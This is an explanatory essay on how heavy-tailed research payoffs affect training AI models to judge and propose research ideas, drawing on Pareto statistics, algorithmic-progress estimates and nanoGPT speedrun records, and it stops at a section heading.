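# Heavy-tailed research payoffs and learning research judgment from rare breakthroughs

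## Research judgment, its training signal and the meaning of a heavy tail

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the ability to tell in advance which ideas or experiments are worth pursuing. It matters in any science because researchers have more ideas than they have time, money and equipment to test. In artificial intelligence (AI) it has also become an engineering problem, since language models now do research themselves. They think of a change to a training method, write the code, run the experiment and read the result. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) identify experiments as the bottleneck, because new ideas come quickly and easily but training runs are slow, and many of the ideas that agents try do not improve the score.

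A model could learn research judgment roughly as people do, from how past ideas turned out. But most ideas yield little, and a few account for much of the total value, such as a new architecture (the layout of a neural network) or a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights during training). The model would therefore train on many failures and small gains, but very few examples of the high-value ideas it most needs to recognise.

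### Judging ideas and proposing them

Definitions of research judgment differ in breadth. *IdeaTaste* (2026) includes choosing what to read, as well as choosing problems and methods. Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) includes designing experiments and interpreting their results, but measures only this experimental part. On its scale, a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the compute has twice the expert's taste.

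For training, the useful division is between judging ideas and proposing them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) build a separate model for each. A judge model scores or ranks existing ideas, and an idea generator writes new ones. The two abilities don't always occur together, since some people review well but have few ideas of their own.

Judge models usually learn from pairs. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), each example consists of a research goal, two competing ideas and a label for the idea that did better on a set of benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score). *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) does the same with 11,488 pairs drawn from 724 benchmark leaderboards. Tong and colleagues used citations as the outcome and matched papers by field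 and year to obtain 720,341 pairs. These judges are all outcome-trained, meaning that their labels come from how the work turned out. The TASTE benchmark, which Anthropic published in August 2026, uses expert opinion instead. AI safety researchers rated model-written proposals from 1 to 5, and the benchmark keeps the pairs on which agreement was high. Experts can give opinions quickly, including on ideas that would cost too much to run. Outcomes are slower and noisier, but the main reason to want them is that they can contradict the experts.

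A pairwise label records which of two ideas is better, but not by how much. An idea that is slightly better than the alternative gets the same label as one that is five hundred times better. This loses little information when payoffs are all of similar size, but when a few ideas hold much of the value, it omits most of what a research manager would want to know.

### From idea to update

An idea generator can learn directly from experiments. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a complete five-step loop that does this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*.

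1. **Idea.** The generator receives a working piece of baseline code and a request to improve on it. It reasons for a while and then describes one idea in ordinary language. Only the description goes forward.
2. **Implementation.** A second language model turns the description into code. It drafts ten versions of the change in parallel and revises any draft that does not fit the baseline, at most twice. The first draft that fits goes to the next step.
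3. **Experiment.** A scheduler finds free processors and a worker program runs the modified code. One task was to train a small language model of 124 million parameters within 25 minutes, the other to improve the mathematical reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.
4. **Score.** The result becomes a single number, the reward. On the mathematics task this was accuracy on held-out problems. On the other it was the reciprocal of the loss, a measure of prediction error, so that a lower error earned a higher reward. An idea whose code failed to run received 0.
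5. **Update.** A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the generator's weights so that ideas like the high-scoring ones become more likely and ideas like the low-scoring ones less likely. The other components stay fixed, and the loop starts again.

Each round tested 128 or 256 ideas, depending on the task, and needed up to 1,024 graphics processors at once. Few laboratories can afford many such rounds, so a generator has few outcomes to learn from by the standards of machine learning.

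The reward also depends on who implements the idea. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude-4.5-Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when the same model wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. A reward of zero can therefore result from a bad idea or from faulty code. Bansal and colleagues found that the implementer mattered less on smaller data-science tasks. When two models implemented the same 66 ideas, their results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 58 of the ideas. Ideas with exact settings gave the same result with either model, while some of the discrepancies came from open-ended ideas that left choices to the implementer. If this pattern holds more widely, the reward is noisiest for open-ended ideas, and ambitious proposals are often open-ended.

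A variant that takes fewer resources skips the experiment and uses a judge model to supply the reward. Tong and colleagues had their judge compare every pair of ideas in a batch, and rewarded each idea with the share of comparisons it won. Because the generator is trained on the judge's decisions, it also learns the judge's errors.

### Heavy tails and the tail index

The payoff of an idea is the value it turns out to have, on any scale, such as speedup, accuracy, citations or money. A distribution of payoffs or other quantities has a heavy tail when very large values are rare but still common enough to make up much of the total. Wealth is the standard example. Human height, by contrast, clusters around a typical value, so no single person adds noticeably to the combined height of a city's residents.

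The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe incomes. It has a smallest value u, and the chance that a payoff X exceeds some level x is

P(X > x) = (u/x)^α, for x at or above u.

The exponent α (alpha), called the tail index, determines how quickly large values become rare. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Payoffs above 10u are a thousand times rarer than payoffs above u when α = 3, but only about twenty times rarer when α = 1.31.

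From this formula one can work out how much of the total the best ideas hold. Rank all ideas by payoff and take the top fraction q. The level that an idea must exceed to belong to this group is u × q^(−1/α). A convenient property of the Pareto distribution, which Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, derive, is that the average of all values above any level equals that level times α/(α − 1), provided α is greater than 1. The overall average is u times the same factor. The top group's share of the total is its size q times its average, divided by the overall average. The factor and the u cancel, and what remains is

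share of the top fraction q = q^(1 − 1/α).

If α = 1.31 and the smallest payoff is 1, the average payoff is about 4.2, although half of all ideas have payoffs below 1.7. The top 1% of ideas have payoffs above about 34 and average about 142. They account for 0.01 × 142 / 4.2, or about 34%, of the total payoff, and the top 10% account for about 58%. If α = 3, the top 1% account for only about 5%.

| Tail index α | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% | Variance |
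|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 53% | 73% | infinite |
| 1.31 | 34% | 58% | infinite |
| 2 | 10% | 32% | infinite |
| 3 | 5% | 22% | finite |

The first row shows Pareto's rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, which corresponds to a tail index of about 1.16 (*Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics*, 2013).

The last column depends on the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. According to the formulas in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a Pareto distribution has a finite variance only if α is greater than 2, and a finite mean only if α is greater than 1. Otherwise the sums that define them grow without bound.

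One can compute an average and a variance for any finite set of results. But Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that when the mean is infinite, the average of one sample is not a reliable guide to the average of the next, because a sample occasionally contains a value so large that it dominates the rest. (Newman's exponent describes the density of the distribution and is larger than the tail index by one, which often causes confusion between texts.) Between α = 1 and α = 2, the problem is milder but harder to notice. The average settles as data accumulate, but the measured variance does not, so the textbook margin of error, which depends on the variance, is unreliable.

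Real data seldom follow a Pareto distribution over their whole range. The tail index describes only the largest values. The definition in *Economic Networks* (2022) requires the chance of exceeding x to fall in proportion to x^(−α) once x is large, and doesn't restrict smaller values. Other distributions, such as the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, can also look very uneven without following a power law. The share formula is best used to turn a tail index into a rough picture of concentration. In Newman's data, for example, citations have a tail index of about 2 for papers cited at least 100 times.

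### A safe idea and a bold idea

In a simple invented example, a research group can pursue two types of idea. A safe, or incremental, idea always has a payoff of 1. A bold idea has a 1 in 200 chance of being a breakthrough, with a payoff of 500, and otherwise has a payoff of 0.

The bold idea's mean payoff is 500/200 = 2.5, two and a half times that of the safe idea. Its variance is 500²/200 − 2.5², or about 1,244, so its standard deviation is about 35, fourteen times the mean. The example isn't heavy-tailed in the strict mathematical sense, because no payoff exceeds 500 and the mean and variance are therefore both finite. But it still has the feature that matters for learning, which is that all the value of the bold ideas comes from half a percent of them.

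Which type a trained generator should prefer depends on the objective. Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximise expected reward, the average reward over everything the model might propose, weighted by how likely the model is to propose it. Tong and colleagues define a generator's ability in the same way, as the expected impact of its ideas. A generator that proposes bold ideas with probability p and safe ones otherwise has an expected reward of 1 + 1.5p, so it does best by proposing only bold ideas. When expected reward is calculated exactly, the objective therefore favours bold ideas here without any added preference for risk.

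Best-of-k is the average score of the best of k independent attempts by the model. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, train models on this quantity directly. Ten safe ideas have a best result of 1. Ten bold ideas have about a 4.9% chance of containing at least one breakthrough, so their Best-of-10 is about 24. The advantage of boldness grows from 2.5 to 1 to about 24 to 1 because failed attempts don't lower the score when another attempt succeeds.

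Research careers work much like this, according to the AI researcher Jason Wei. In *AI research is a max-performance domain*, Wei writes that a researcher can have dozens of failed projects a year and still succeed with one seminal work every few years. The comparison has limits when each failure uses up a thousand processors, because best-of-k doesn't count the compute used by failures. Whoever chooses k has to account for it.

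To pursue the objective, Si and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes as the workhorse for training language models to reason. In GRPO, the model produces a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely, within limits that keep any one update small. Suppose four ideas earn rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2. Their scores are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Rewards of 0, 100, 100 and 200 would give the same scores, because the calculation keeps each idea's relative standing in its group but removes the absolute scale of the rewards.

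Learning from payoffs like those of the bold idea is difficult for three reasons. First, estimates are unreliable. A laboratory that tries 100 bold ideas has a 61% chance of seeing no breakthrough, and would then estimate their average payoff at zero. Second, positive examples are scarce. A record of 1,000 bold ideas contains about five breakthroughs, too few to show what successful ideas have in common. Third, training can drift toward safe ideas even when the objective favours bold ones, because each update uses a limited group of results in which the bold ideas have usually all failed. Si and colleagues found a similar pattern on real research tasks, where training raised the average reward of the generator's ideas but did not improve the best ones.

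## How unevenly research payoffs are distributed

How serious these difficulties are depends on how uneven real payoffs are. The oldest measurements are of money earned from patents and drugs. The evidence on machine learning is newer and comes mostly from experiments that measure how much each innovation reduces the compute needed to train a model.

### Patents, drugs and citations

Sornette (2007), in *Nurturing Breakthroughs*, compares several estimates from industry. The economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon had calculated the present value of new drugs (their earnings, discounted for the years taken to earn them), ranked the drugs by value, and divided them into ten equal groups. Sornette found that the values fit a power law with a tail index of about 2/3.

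An index below 1 implies an infinite mean, in which case the best drug can account for a large share of total earnings however many drugs there are. Real average earnings are finite because the number of patients is limited, and a fit to ten groups could be far off. Even as a rough description, though, the fit implies that a typical drug's earnings are a very poor guide to the value of drug research as a whole.

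Other estimates vary with the type of payoff. Newman supplied the figure for citations in the table below, and the rest come from Sornette.

| Payoff | Data | Estimated tail |
|---|---|---|
| Value of new drugs | Grabowski and Vernon's ten groups | power law, α about 2/3 |
| University patent royalties, drug profits, returns on technology start-ups | samples collected by the economist F. M. Scherer | α below 1 for the largest values, with a poorer fit for small ones |
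| Value of patents | about 800 high-value patents, studied by Dietmar Harhoff and Scherer | log-normal |
| Cinema revenue | the 100 top Hollywood films, over twenty years | power law, α about 1.5 |
| Citations | papers cited at least 100 times | power law, α about 2 |

Citations have a thinner tail than drug earnings or royalties. The choice of outcome measure therefore affects how rare and how large breakthroughs appear in a judge model's training data, with citations giving a less extreme distribution than revenue.

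Measuring ideas by the money they earn may also exaggerate the differences between them. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) discusses a similar problem with salaries. The best-paid researchers at leading AI companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, but they need not be ten times better. When one person's work can reach an entire market, and several weaker contributors can't replace that person, a small advantage in quality can produce a large difference in income. The same could happen with two drugs for one disease, if doctors prescribe the slightly better drug to nearly everyone. The difference in revenue would then overstate how much better the idea behind that drug was.

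### Power law or log-normal

A log-normal distribution best fit the patent values Harhoff and Scherer studied, and they strongly rejected a power law for their full sample. One plausible explanation is that a patent's value is the product of many factors, such as market size, price and the years before a substitute appears. The logarithm of that product is a sum of many terms, and such sums tend to follow a bell curve. Epoch AI makes the same point about researchers whose skills multiply one another.

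A log-normal distribution always has a finite mean and variance, so sample averages eventually settle, however slowly, whereas averages from a power law with an index of 2/3 never do. We can tell the two distributions apart only by their largest values, and a sample of a few hundred contains very few of these.

Suppose the values of 800 patents follow a log-normal distribution, and the natural logarithms of those values have a standard deviation of 2. The Hill estimator, the usual method of estimating a tail index, uses only the values above a chosen threshold. It divides each of these values by the threshold, takes the logarithm of each result, averages the logarithms and takes the reciprocal of the average. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of values above the threshold.

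The method would typically give an index of about 1.06 (standard error 0.12) for the top 80 patents and about 1.5 (standard error 0.5) for the top 8. A true power law has the same index at every threshold, so the increase is the evidence for a log-normal. But the increase is smaller than the standard error of the second estimate, so a researcher could easily attribute it to chance.

Harhoff and Scherer could reject the power law because they tested the whole sample, but most of those patents lie outside the extreme tail, so the test provides little evidence about the few most valuable ones. Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen, who studied both patent values and patent citations, took an intermediate position in 2007, concluding that most of the data resembles a log-normal but the tail is heavier than a log-normal's.

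Log-normal and Pareto distributions can concentrate value to a similar degree. The top 1% of patents hold about 37% of the total value in the log-normal example and 34% in a Pareto distribution with α = 1.31. A learner faces a shortage of valuable examples in both cases, and which distribution is correct mainly affects how much the learner would gain from more data.

### The Transformer and the smaller changes

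*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) divides past progress in language models among individual innovations and measures each one as a compute-equivalent gain. A method with a gain of 3 matches the performance of the older method using a third of the computation.

They began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They then measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the gains were modest:

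- The SwiGLU activation function, which transforms signals inside the network, gave a gain of 1.17 over its predecessor.
- Rotary encodings, a way of representing the order of words, gave 1.44.
- The AdamW optimizer gave 1.67 over plain stochastic gradient descent.
- A change in the position of normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, gave 1.87. A change in its type gave only 1.09.
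- Different schedules for the learning rate, the size of each training step, changed efficiency by less than 5%.

When the researchers reversed four changes together, they measured a combined gain of only 1.33×, compared with the 3.55× expected from multiplying the four separate gains. An innovation's payoff therefore depends on what else is in the system, and multiplying separately published gains overstates total progress.

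The largest gain came from the Transformer. Before its introduction in 2017, strong language models were often LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one word at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at several small sizes, fitted curves to the results and extended the curves to the amount of computation that leading models used in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a 3,360-fold total gain over the LSTM. Switching to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" rule, which improved how developers split computation between model size and training data, contributes a factor of 3.7. All the other innovations in the estimate contribute a combined factor of 2.6.

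These factors multiply, so a fair way to assign shares of the total gain is to compare their logarithms. By this measure, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88%.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that Gundlach and colleagues extended results from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. They tested how much this affects their estimate by raising and lowering the difference between the two curves' slopes by 25%. They held the measured result at 10^16 operations fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The total is therefore very uncertain, but the two large innovations accounted for most of it in every version.

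The estimate also doesn't cover everything. A statistical study by Ho and colleagues (2024) put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000, about 6.5 times as high. Better training data and many small innovations that the experiments left out could each explain part of the difference. Even if small innovations explained the whole difference, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule would still account for about 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

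Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a different pattern for 2019 to 2025. Its experiments combined model designs and training datasets from different years in that period. Better data gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better model designs. Every design was already a Transformer, so the largest innovation, the Transformer itself, came before the period. The data improved through broader collection and better text extraction and filtering, which researchers can test one at a time. The models were small, however, and larger ones may benefit less from careful filtering.

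### New optimizers against a fair baseline

Optimizers are a good test of whether published gains are real, because researchers have proposed so many. Papers commonly report that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such alternatives with AdamW on models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and tuned the settings of every optimizer with equal care.

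No alternative optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and for the largest models the best was only about 1.1 times as fast. Much of the published improvement came from comparisons with weak baselines, since adjusting the learning rate alone could make AdamW twice as fast in a widely copied setup. The best optimizers all used whole matrices to adjust the updates, and they differed little from one another in smaller models.

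In fair comparisons, the payoffs of new optimizers cover a narrow range, and their order can change with the setup. Muon, one of the matrix-based optimizers, was the best choice when training data were limited, but two others overtook it when the researchers used eight times the usual amount of data for the model's size. In a parallel study, Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference largely to batch size, the amount of data in each update. A judge model that learns from such comparisons may therefore learn as much about the setup as about the idea.

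### Record by record in the nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a language model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. It provides an unusually detailed history of improvements to a single task. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the records up to number 21, over which training time fell from 45 minutes to 2.93 minutes by January 2025.

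Comparing each record with the one before gives 20 steps. The three largest account for about 40% of the logarithmic gain, whereas three equal steps would account for 15%. The gains are uneven but far from extreme, since the largest step is less than five times the median. The three largest steps were a tuned learning rate with rotary encodings, a package of four changes to the architecture and its starting values, and a switch to FlexAttention, a software library for attention, the operation a Transformer uses to relate words to one another. Record 3, which introduced Muon to the contest, contributed only about 8% of the gain.

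The answer also depends on the scale. Measured in minutes saved, the top three steps account for 65% of the total and Muon is one of them, because early improvements had more minutes to save. Anyone training a model on such records has to decide which scale represents value before deciding which ideas were breakthroughs.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, classified all 77 records up to March 2026, by which time the total speedup was 31 times. Shallow ideas, such as upgrading a library, and moderate ones, such as carefully adapting a known method, together produced a speedup of about 21 times, or 89% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Deeper inventions produced the remaining factor of about 1.5.

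METR (2026) published a further analysis in July that focused on records 19 to 82. These records cut the training time by another 57%, and no single one cut it by more than 8%. The next table compares how concentrated the gains were in these histories.

| History | Total gain | Largest contributions | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3,360 times | Transformer | 72% |
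| The same | 3,360 times | Transformer and Chinchilla rule | 88% |
| Speedrun to record 21 (Jordan) | 15 times | three of 20 steps | 40% |
| Speedrun, records 19–82 (METR) | 2.3 times | largest single record | at most 10% |

### The case for many small gains

The speedrun fits an old argument that technology advances mainly through small improvements that add up. The economist Robin Hanson has long defended this view against people who expect a few large insights to decide the future of AI. Katja Grace's 2013 study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found mostly smooth improvement on a scale of years in fields such as chess programs and factoring large numbers.

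Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a recent version of this argument in *Automating AI Research*. Clark accepts that ideas such as the Transformer occasionally reshape the field, but argues that most progress comes from enlarging a system that works, finding and fixing what breaks, and enlarging it again. If so, AI systems could automate much of AI research without having many original ideas.

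The later speedrun records strongly support this view. METR estimates that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, and that this figure stayed roughly constant while the training time halved. Progress over shorter periods was less regular. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell by a fifth in three months. But these bursts came from many small steps rather than a single idea.

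There are two reasons not to generalise from the speedrun to all AI research. First, the contest began with a Transformer, so its baseline already included the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. Second, many small steps in the contest used larger inventions from elsewhere. For example, METR classified the switch to FlexAttention as shallow because the contestant only had to adopt the library, although the library is sophisticated. Ideas taken directly from papers or libraries produced a speedup of 6.7 times, compared with 1.6 times for ideas that originated in the contest. METR also estimates that an original idea took about eight times as much effort per 1% of speedup as an imported one.

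Defenders of the incremental view can similarly object to the large share of the payoff credited to the Transformer, because it combined attention, normalization and skip connections, all of which existed before 2017. Whether it counts as one breakthrough or the last of several steps depends on where one draws the boundary of an idea. A judge model usually evaluates a single proposal, and the proposal to build a Transformer had a far larger payoff than any later adjustment to it.

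On balance, the incremental view describes work within an established design well but understates changes from one design to another. Both kinds of evidence are compatible with a heavy tail. A distribution with rare breakthroughs produces long periods without any, and the data from those periods look like steady progress. This is a problem for training because the most plentiful and best-documented records come from these periods. A judge model could learn to rank speedrun ideas very accurately without training on any example that resembles the Transformer.

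### Payoffs that change with scale and refinement

The payoff of some ideas depends on how much computation people use, and the Transformer is the clearest case. In the fits by Gundlach and colleagues, the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−0.093) for a Transformer and C^(−0.067) for an LSTM, where C is the amount of computation. To match an LSTM trained with computation C, a Transformer needs an amount proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The Transformer's gain is C divided by that amount, so it grows in proportion to C^0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in computation.

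The measured gain was 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one. The extrapolated gain is 77 for the scale of 2017 and 352 for that of 2023. A dataset of research outcomes could therefore give the same idea very different labels, depending on when and at what scale someone recorded the result. Some ideas might even perform worse than their predecessors in small experiments and better in large ones, according to Gundlach and colleagues, and a laboratory that ran only small experiments would reject them.

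Later refinements can have a similar effect. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each word, and Gundlach and colleagues assigned them a constant gain of 2. The research organisation Forethought disputes this in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, citing one study that estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations and another that estimates 20 at 10^20. Their estimates differ, but both studies find that the gain increases with scale. Researchers have also found better ways to choose the number of experts as models grow, so part of the value came from work done after the original idea. Citations can also come late, since some novel papers attract little attention for years.

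A research result can be a breakthrough even if the improvement is small. The Muon optimizer's speed advantage shrank as models grew in tests by Wen and colleagues, but METR still classes it as the speedrun's breakthrough because the developers of large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. Even a small speedup is valuable at that scale. On a training run that costs $100 million, an optimizer that is 1.1 times as fast saves about $9 million, and every later run that uses it also saves money.

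### Missing failures and the hit rates of automated research

Published records also leave out nearly all failures. In interviews with METR, two prolific speedrun contributors said most of their time had gone into ideas that did not work. One had spent about 20 hours on dead ends around a single contribution. None of these attempts appear in the list of records.

This omission makes payoffs look more even than they are. The three largest steps in Jordan's list are 15% of the steps and account for 40% of the gain. In a Pareto distribution, that concentration corresponds to a tail index of about 1.9. If nine failed ideas had preceded each step, the same three steps would be 1.5% of all attempts and still account for 40% of the gain, and the index would be about 1.3. The number of failures is invented and real failures don't follow a Pareto distribution, so the indices are only rough guides.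 But the calculation shows how a fairly even list of successes can come from a very uneven set of attempts.

Automated research systems can save every attempt, as companies do when they test changes to a website or a search engine such as Bing. Researchers can then estimate the hit rate, the share of attempts that succeed. METR had six AI models work on the speedrun, starting from record 78, and spent up to $10,000 on each run. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, and METR lists five main changes among them. The speedrun's maintainer considered four of the five good enough to merge, which is less than 1% of the versions. Together, GPT-5.5's changes made training about 1% faster. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%, and most of its confirmed gain came from one change to the training schedule.

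Those 650 versions were mostly variations on a few settings, so the hit rate per distinct idea would be higher. Hit rates also become outdated quickly as models improve. Two older models in the same test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

Clark reports that mathematicians used a system based on Google's Gemini to attempt about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, and obtained 13 solutions. They judged one of the 13 to be of somewhat broader interest. The success rate was therefore about 2% for solutions of any kind and about 1 in 700 for solutions of broader interest. The 1 in 200 chance of a breakthrough in the invented example lies between these two rates.

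A larger experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), gave two AI agents about 10,000 training runs in a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The agents lowered the human record of 2,990 training steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction, mainly by combining and tuning methods that people had already published. In one session, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty test, and none of the resulting ideas improved on the baseline.

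The agents may have judged some of those ideas failures too early. They often abandoned a new optimizer after testing it without adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate. Prime Intellect gives the related optimizers Shampoo and SOAP as an example from the first session. The agents' final record used SOAP for part of the network, but a dataset built from the first session alone would have listed SOAP as a failure.

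## Why average outcomes are a poor guide to the value of a kind of idea

When payoffs have a heavy tail, the average result of the ideas someone has tried is usually too low an estimate of what that kind of idea is worth, and occasionally far too high. The same applies when a laboratory rates its researchers by the average payoff of their past projects. The average is unbiased, so the errors would cancel out if one could repeat the whole experiment many times, but a learner usually has the results of only one experiment.

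### Averaging the bold ideas

Suppose a group tries 50 bold ideas, each with a 1 in 200 chance of being worth 500 and otherwise worth nothing, so the true mean is 2.5. There is about a 78% chance (0.995^50) that none succeeds and the group's average is 0, and about a 20% chance that exactly one succeeds and the average is 10. No sample of 50 can average close to 2.5, because the only possible averages are 0, 10, 20 and so on.

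After 200 trials the possible averages are closer together, but the group still has a 37% chance of having seen no breakthrough.

| Breakthroughs in 200 trials | Probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 18% | 5 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 7.5 or more |

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of a single result divided by the square root of the number of trials. Here it is 35/√200, or about 2.5, which is as large as the mean. Reducing it to 0.25 takes 100 times as much data, or 20,000 trials, which would require about 80 to 160 rounds of Si and colleagues' training loop. Finding out only whether bold ideas are better than safe ones takes fewer trials. With 1,600, the average for bold ideas exceeds the safe payoff of 1 about 96% of the time.

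The group can't detect the problem from its own results. If all 200 ideas fail, every result is 0, so the measured standard deviation is also 0 and the textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero around a wrong estimate.

Most payoffs also fall below the mean in smoother distributions. In a Pareto distribution, the fraction below the mean is 1 − ((α − 1)/α)^α, which is 85% when α = 1.31. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) makes the same point about losses, showing that with a tail index of 1.15, more than 90% of outcomes look better than the true average. In a log-normal distribution where the logarithms have a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier patent example, 84% of values lie below the mean.

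The average of a whole sample also tends to fall below the true mean. With α = 1.31 and a smallest payoff of 1, the true mean is about 4.2, and ideas with payoffs above 57 contribute 29% of it. A sample of 200 ideas contains one such idea on average, but 37% of samples contain none, and those samples typically average about 3.0.

For even heavier tails, the error can reverse a comparison between two populations. *Sampling from naturally truncated power laws* (2009) examines finite populations with a tail index below 1, the range in which Sornette placed drug earnings. When two such populations are sampled equally, the sample from the one with the heavier tail typically has the lower average. This systematic shift does not occur above an index of 1, although small samples still tend to have low averages.

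### Rankings of journals and researchers

Publishers rank scientific journals by impact factor, the average number of citations that a journal's papers from the previous two years receive in a year, and a single paper can change this average substantially. *Impact Factor volatility to a single paper* (Antonoyiannakis, 2019) analysed 3.1 million papers in 11,639 journals. At 818 journals, the most cited paper raised the impact factor by more than 25%. At one journal in ten, the top three papers together raised it by more than 50%. *How a Single Paper Affects the Impact Factor* (2019) notes that one article can also decide a university's position in rankings that use citation averages.

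The averages of small samples vary most, so small samples appear at both ends of a ranking. *Impact Factors and the Central Limit Theorem* (Antonoyiannakis, 2018) found this pattern in twenty years of journal data. Small journals appeared at the top, middle and bottom, while the largest stayed close to the overall average. The same paper describes an expensive mistake by the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, which paid to split large schools into smaller ones because small schools were unusually common among the best performers. They were also unusually common among the worst, and the foundation later moved away from the policy.

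Research managers can make this mistake with people. Suppose 100 equally able researchers each try 50 bold ideas. About 78 of them will average 0, about 20 will average 10, and two or three will average 20 or more, all because of luck. A colleague who pursued only safe ideas would average 1 and rank above about 78 of them, despite choosing the less valuable kind of idea. Longer records help. Antonoyiannakis treats a journal's impact as real when it falls outside the range that chance would explain. A manager could apply the same test to a researcher, though few people complete enough bold projects to pass it.

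### How slowly the error shrinks

According to the ordinary central limit theorem, the sum of a large number n of independent results approximately follows a bell curve whose width grows as √n. The average is the sum divided by n, so its error shrinks as 1/√n, and halving the error takes four times the data. The theorem requires a finite variance, which a power law with a tail index between 1 and 2 doesn't have.

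The generalized central limit theorem covers such cases. Amir (2019), in *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*, explains that the distribution of the sum still approaches a definite shape, but one from a wider family, the Lévy stable distributions, which includes the bell curve. When the variance is infinite, the limiting shape depends only on the tails of the original distribution, so the ordinary results, which are nearly all of the data, don't affect it.

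One can find the new rate by considering the largest result. In a Pareto distribution with smallest value u, the expected number of results above x is n(u/x)^α, which equals 1 when x is u × n^(1/α). The largest of n results is therefore usually of about that size. It also sets the scale of the error in the sum, because a very large total usually comes from one very large value. Maleki Almani (2025), in *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics*, gives this property as the definition of a subexponential distribution: the chance that the sum exceeds a very high level is about the same as the chance that the largest value does. *Stable laws and cosmic ray physics* (2016) states the matching result for α between 1 and 2, where the spread of the sum grows in proportion to n^(1/α). Dividing by n gives the error of the average:

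error ∝ n^(−(1 − 1/α)).

At α = 1.31, the error shrinks in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power of about −0.24. Halving the error takes about 19 times as much data, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 17,000 times as much, compared with 100 times for a bell curve.

In the next table, the middle column follows from the formula above. The last column, taken from the statistician Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), gives the number of results from a one-sided stable distribution needed to estimate the average as accurately as 30 results from a bell curve do.

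| Tail index α | Data needed to halve the error | Results equivalent to 30 from a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (bell curve) | 4 times | 30 |
| 1.75 | 5 times | 79 |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 737 |
| 1.375 | 13 times | 8,632 |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 1.88 million |

An average can be unreliable at realistic sample sizes even when the variance is finite. Taleb (2018) calculates in *How Much Data Do You Need?* that a Pareto distribution with α = 3, which has finite variance, needs 543 results to give an average as reliable as one from 30 results on a bell curve. The average for the bold idea is also unreliable, despite its finite variance.

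A learner might subtract a safety margin from every average to avoid overrating a kind of idea that got lucky. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) proves that, under heavy tails, the risk of overrating falls quickly as data accumulate only if the margin grows without limit, which makes the estimate useless.

### Estimators that resist extreme values

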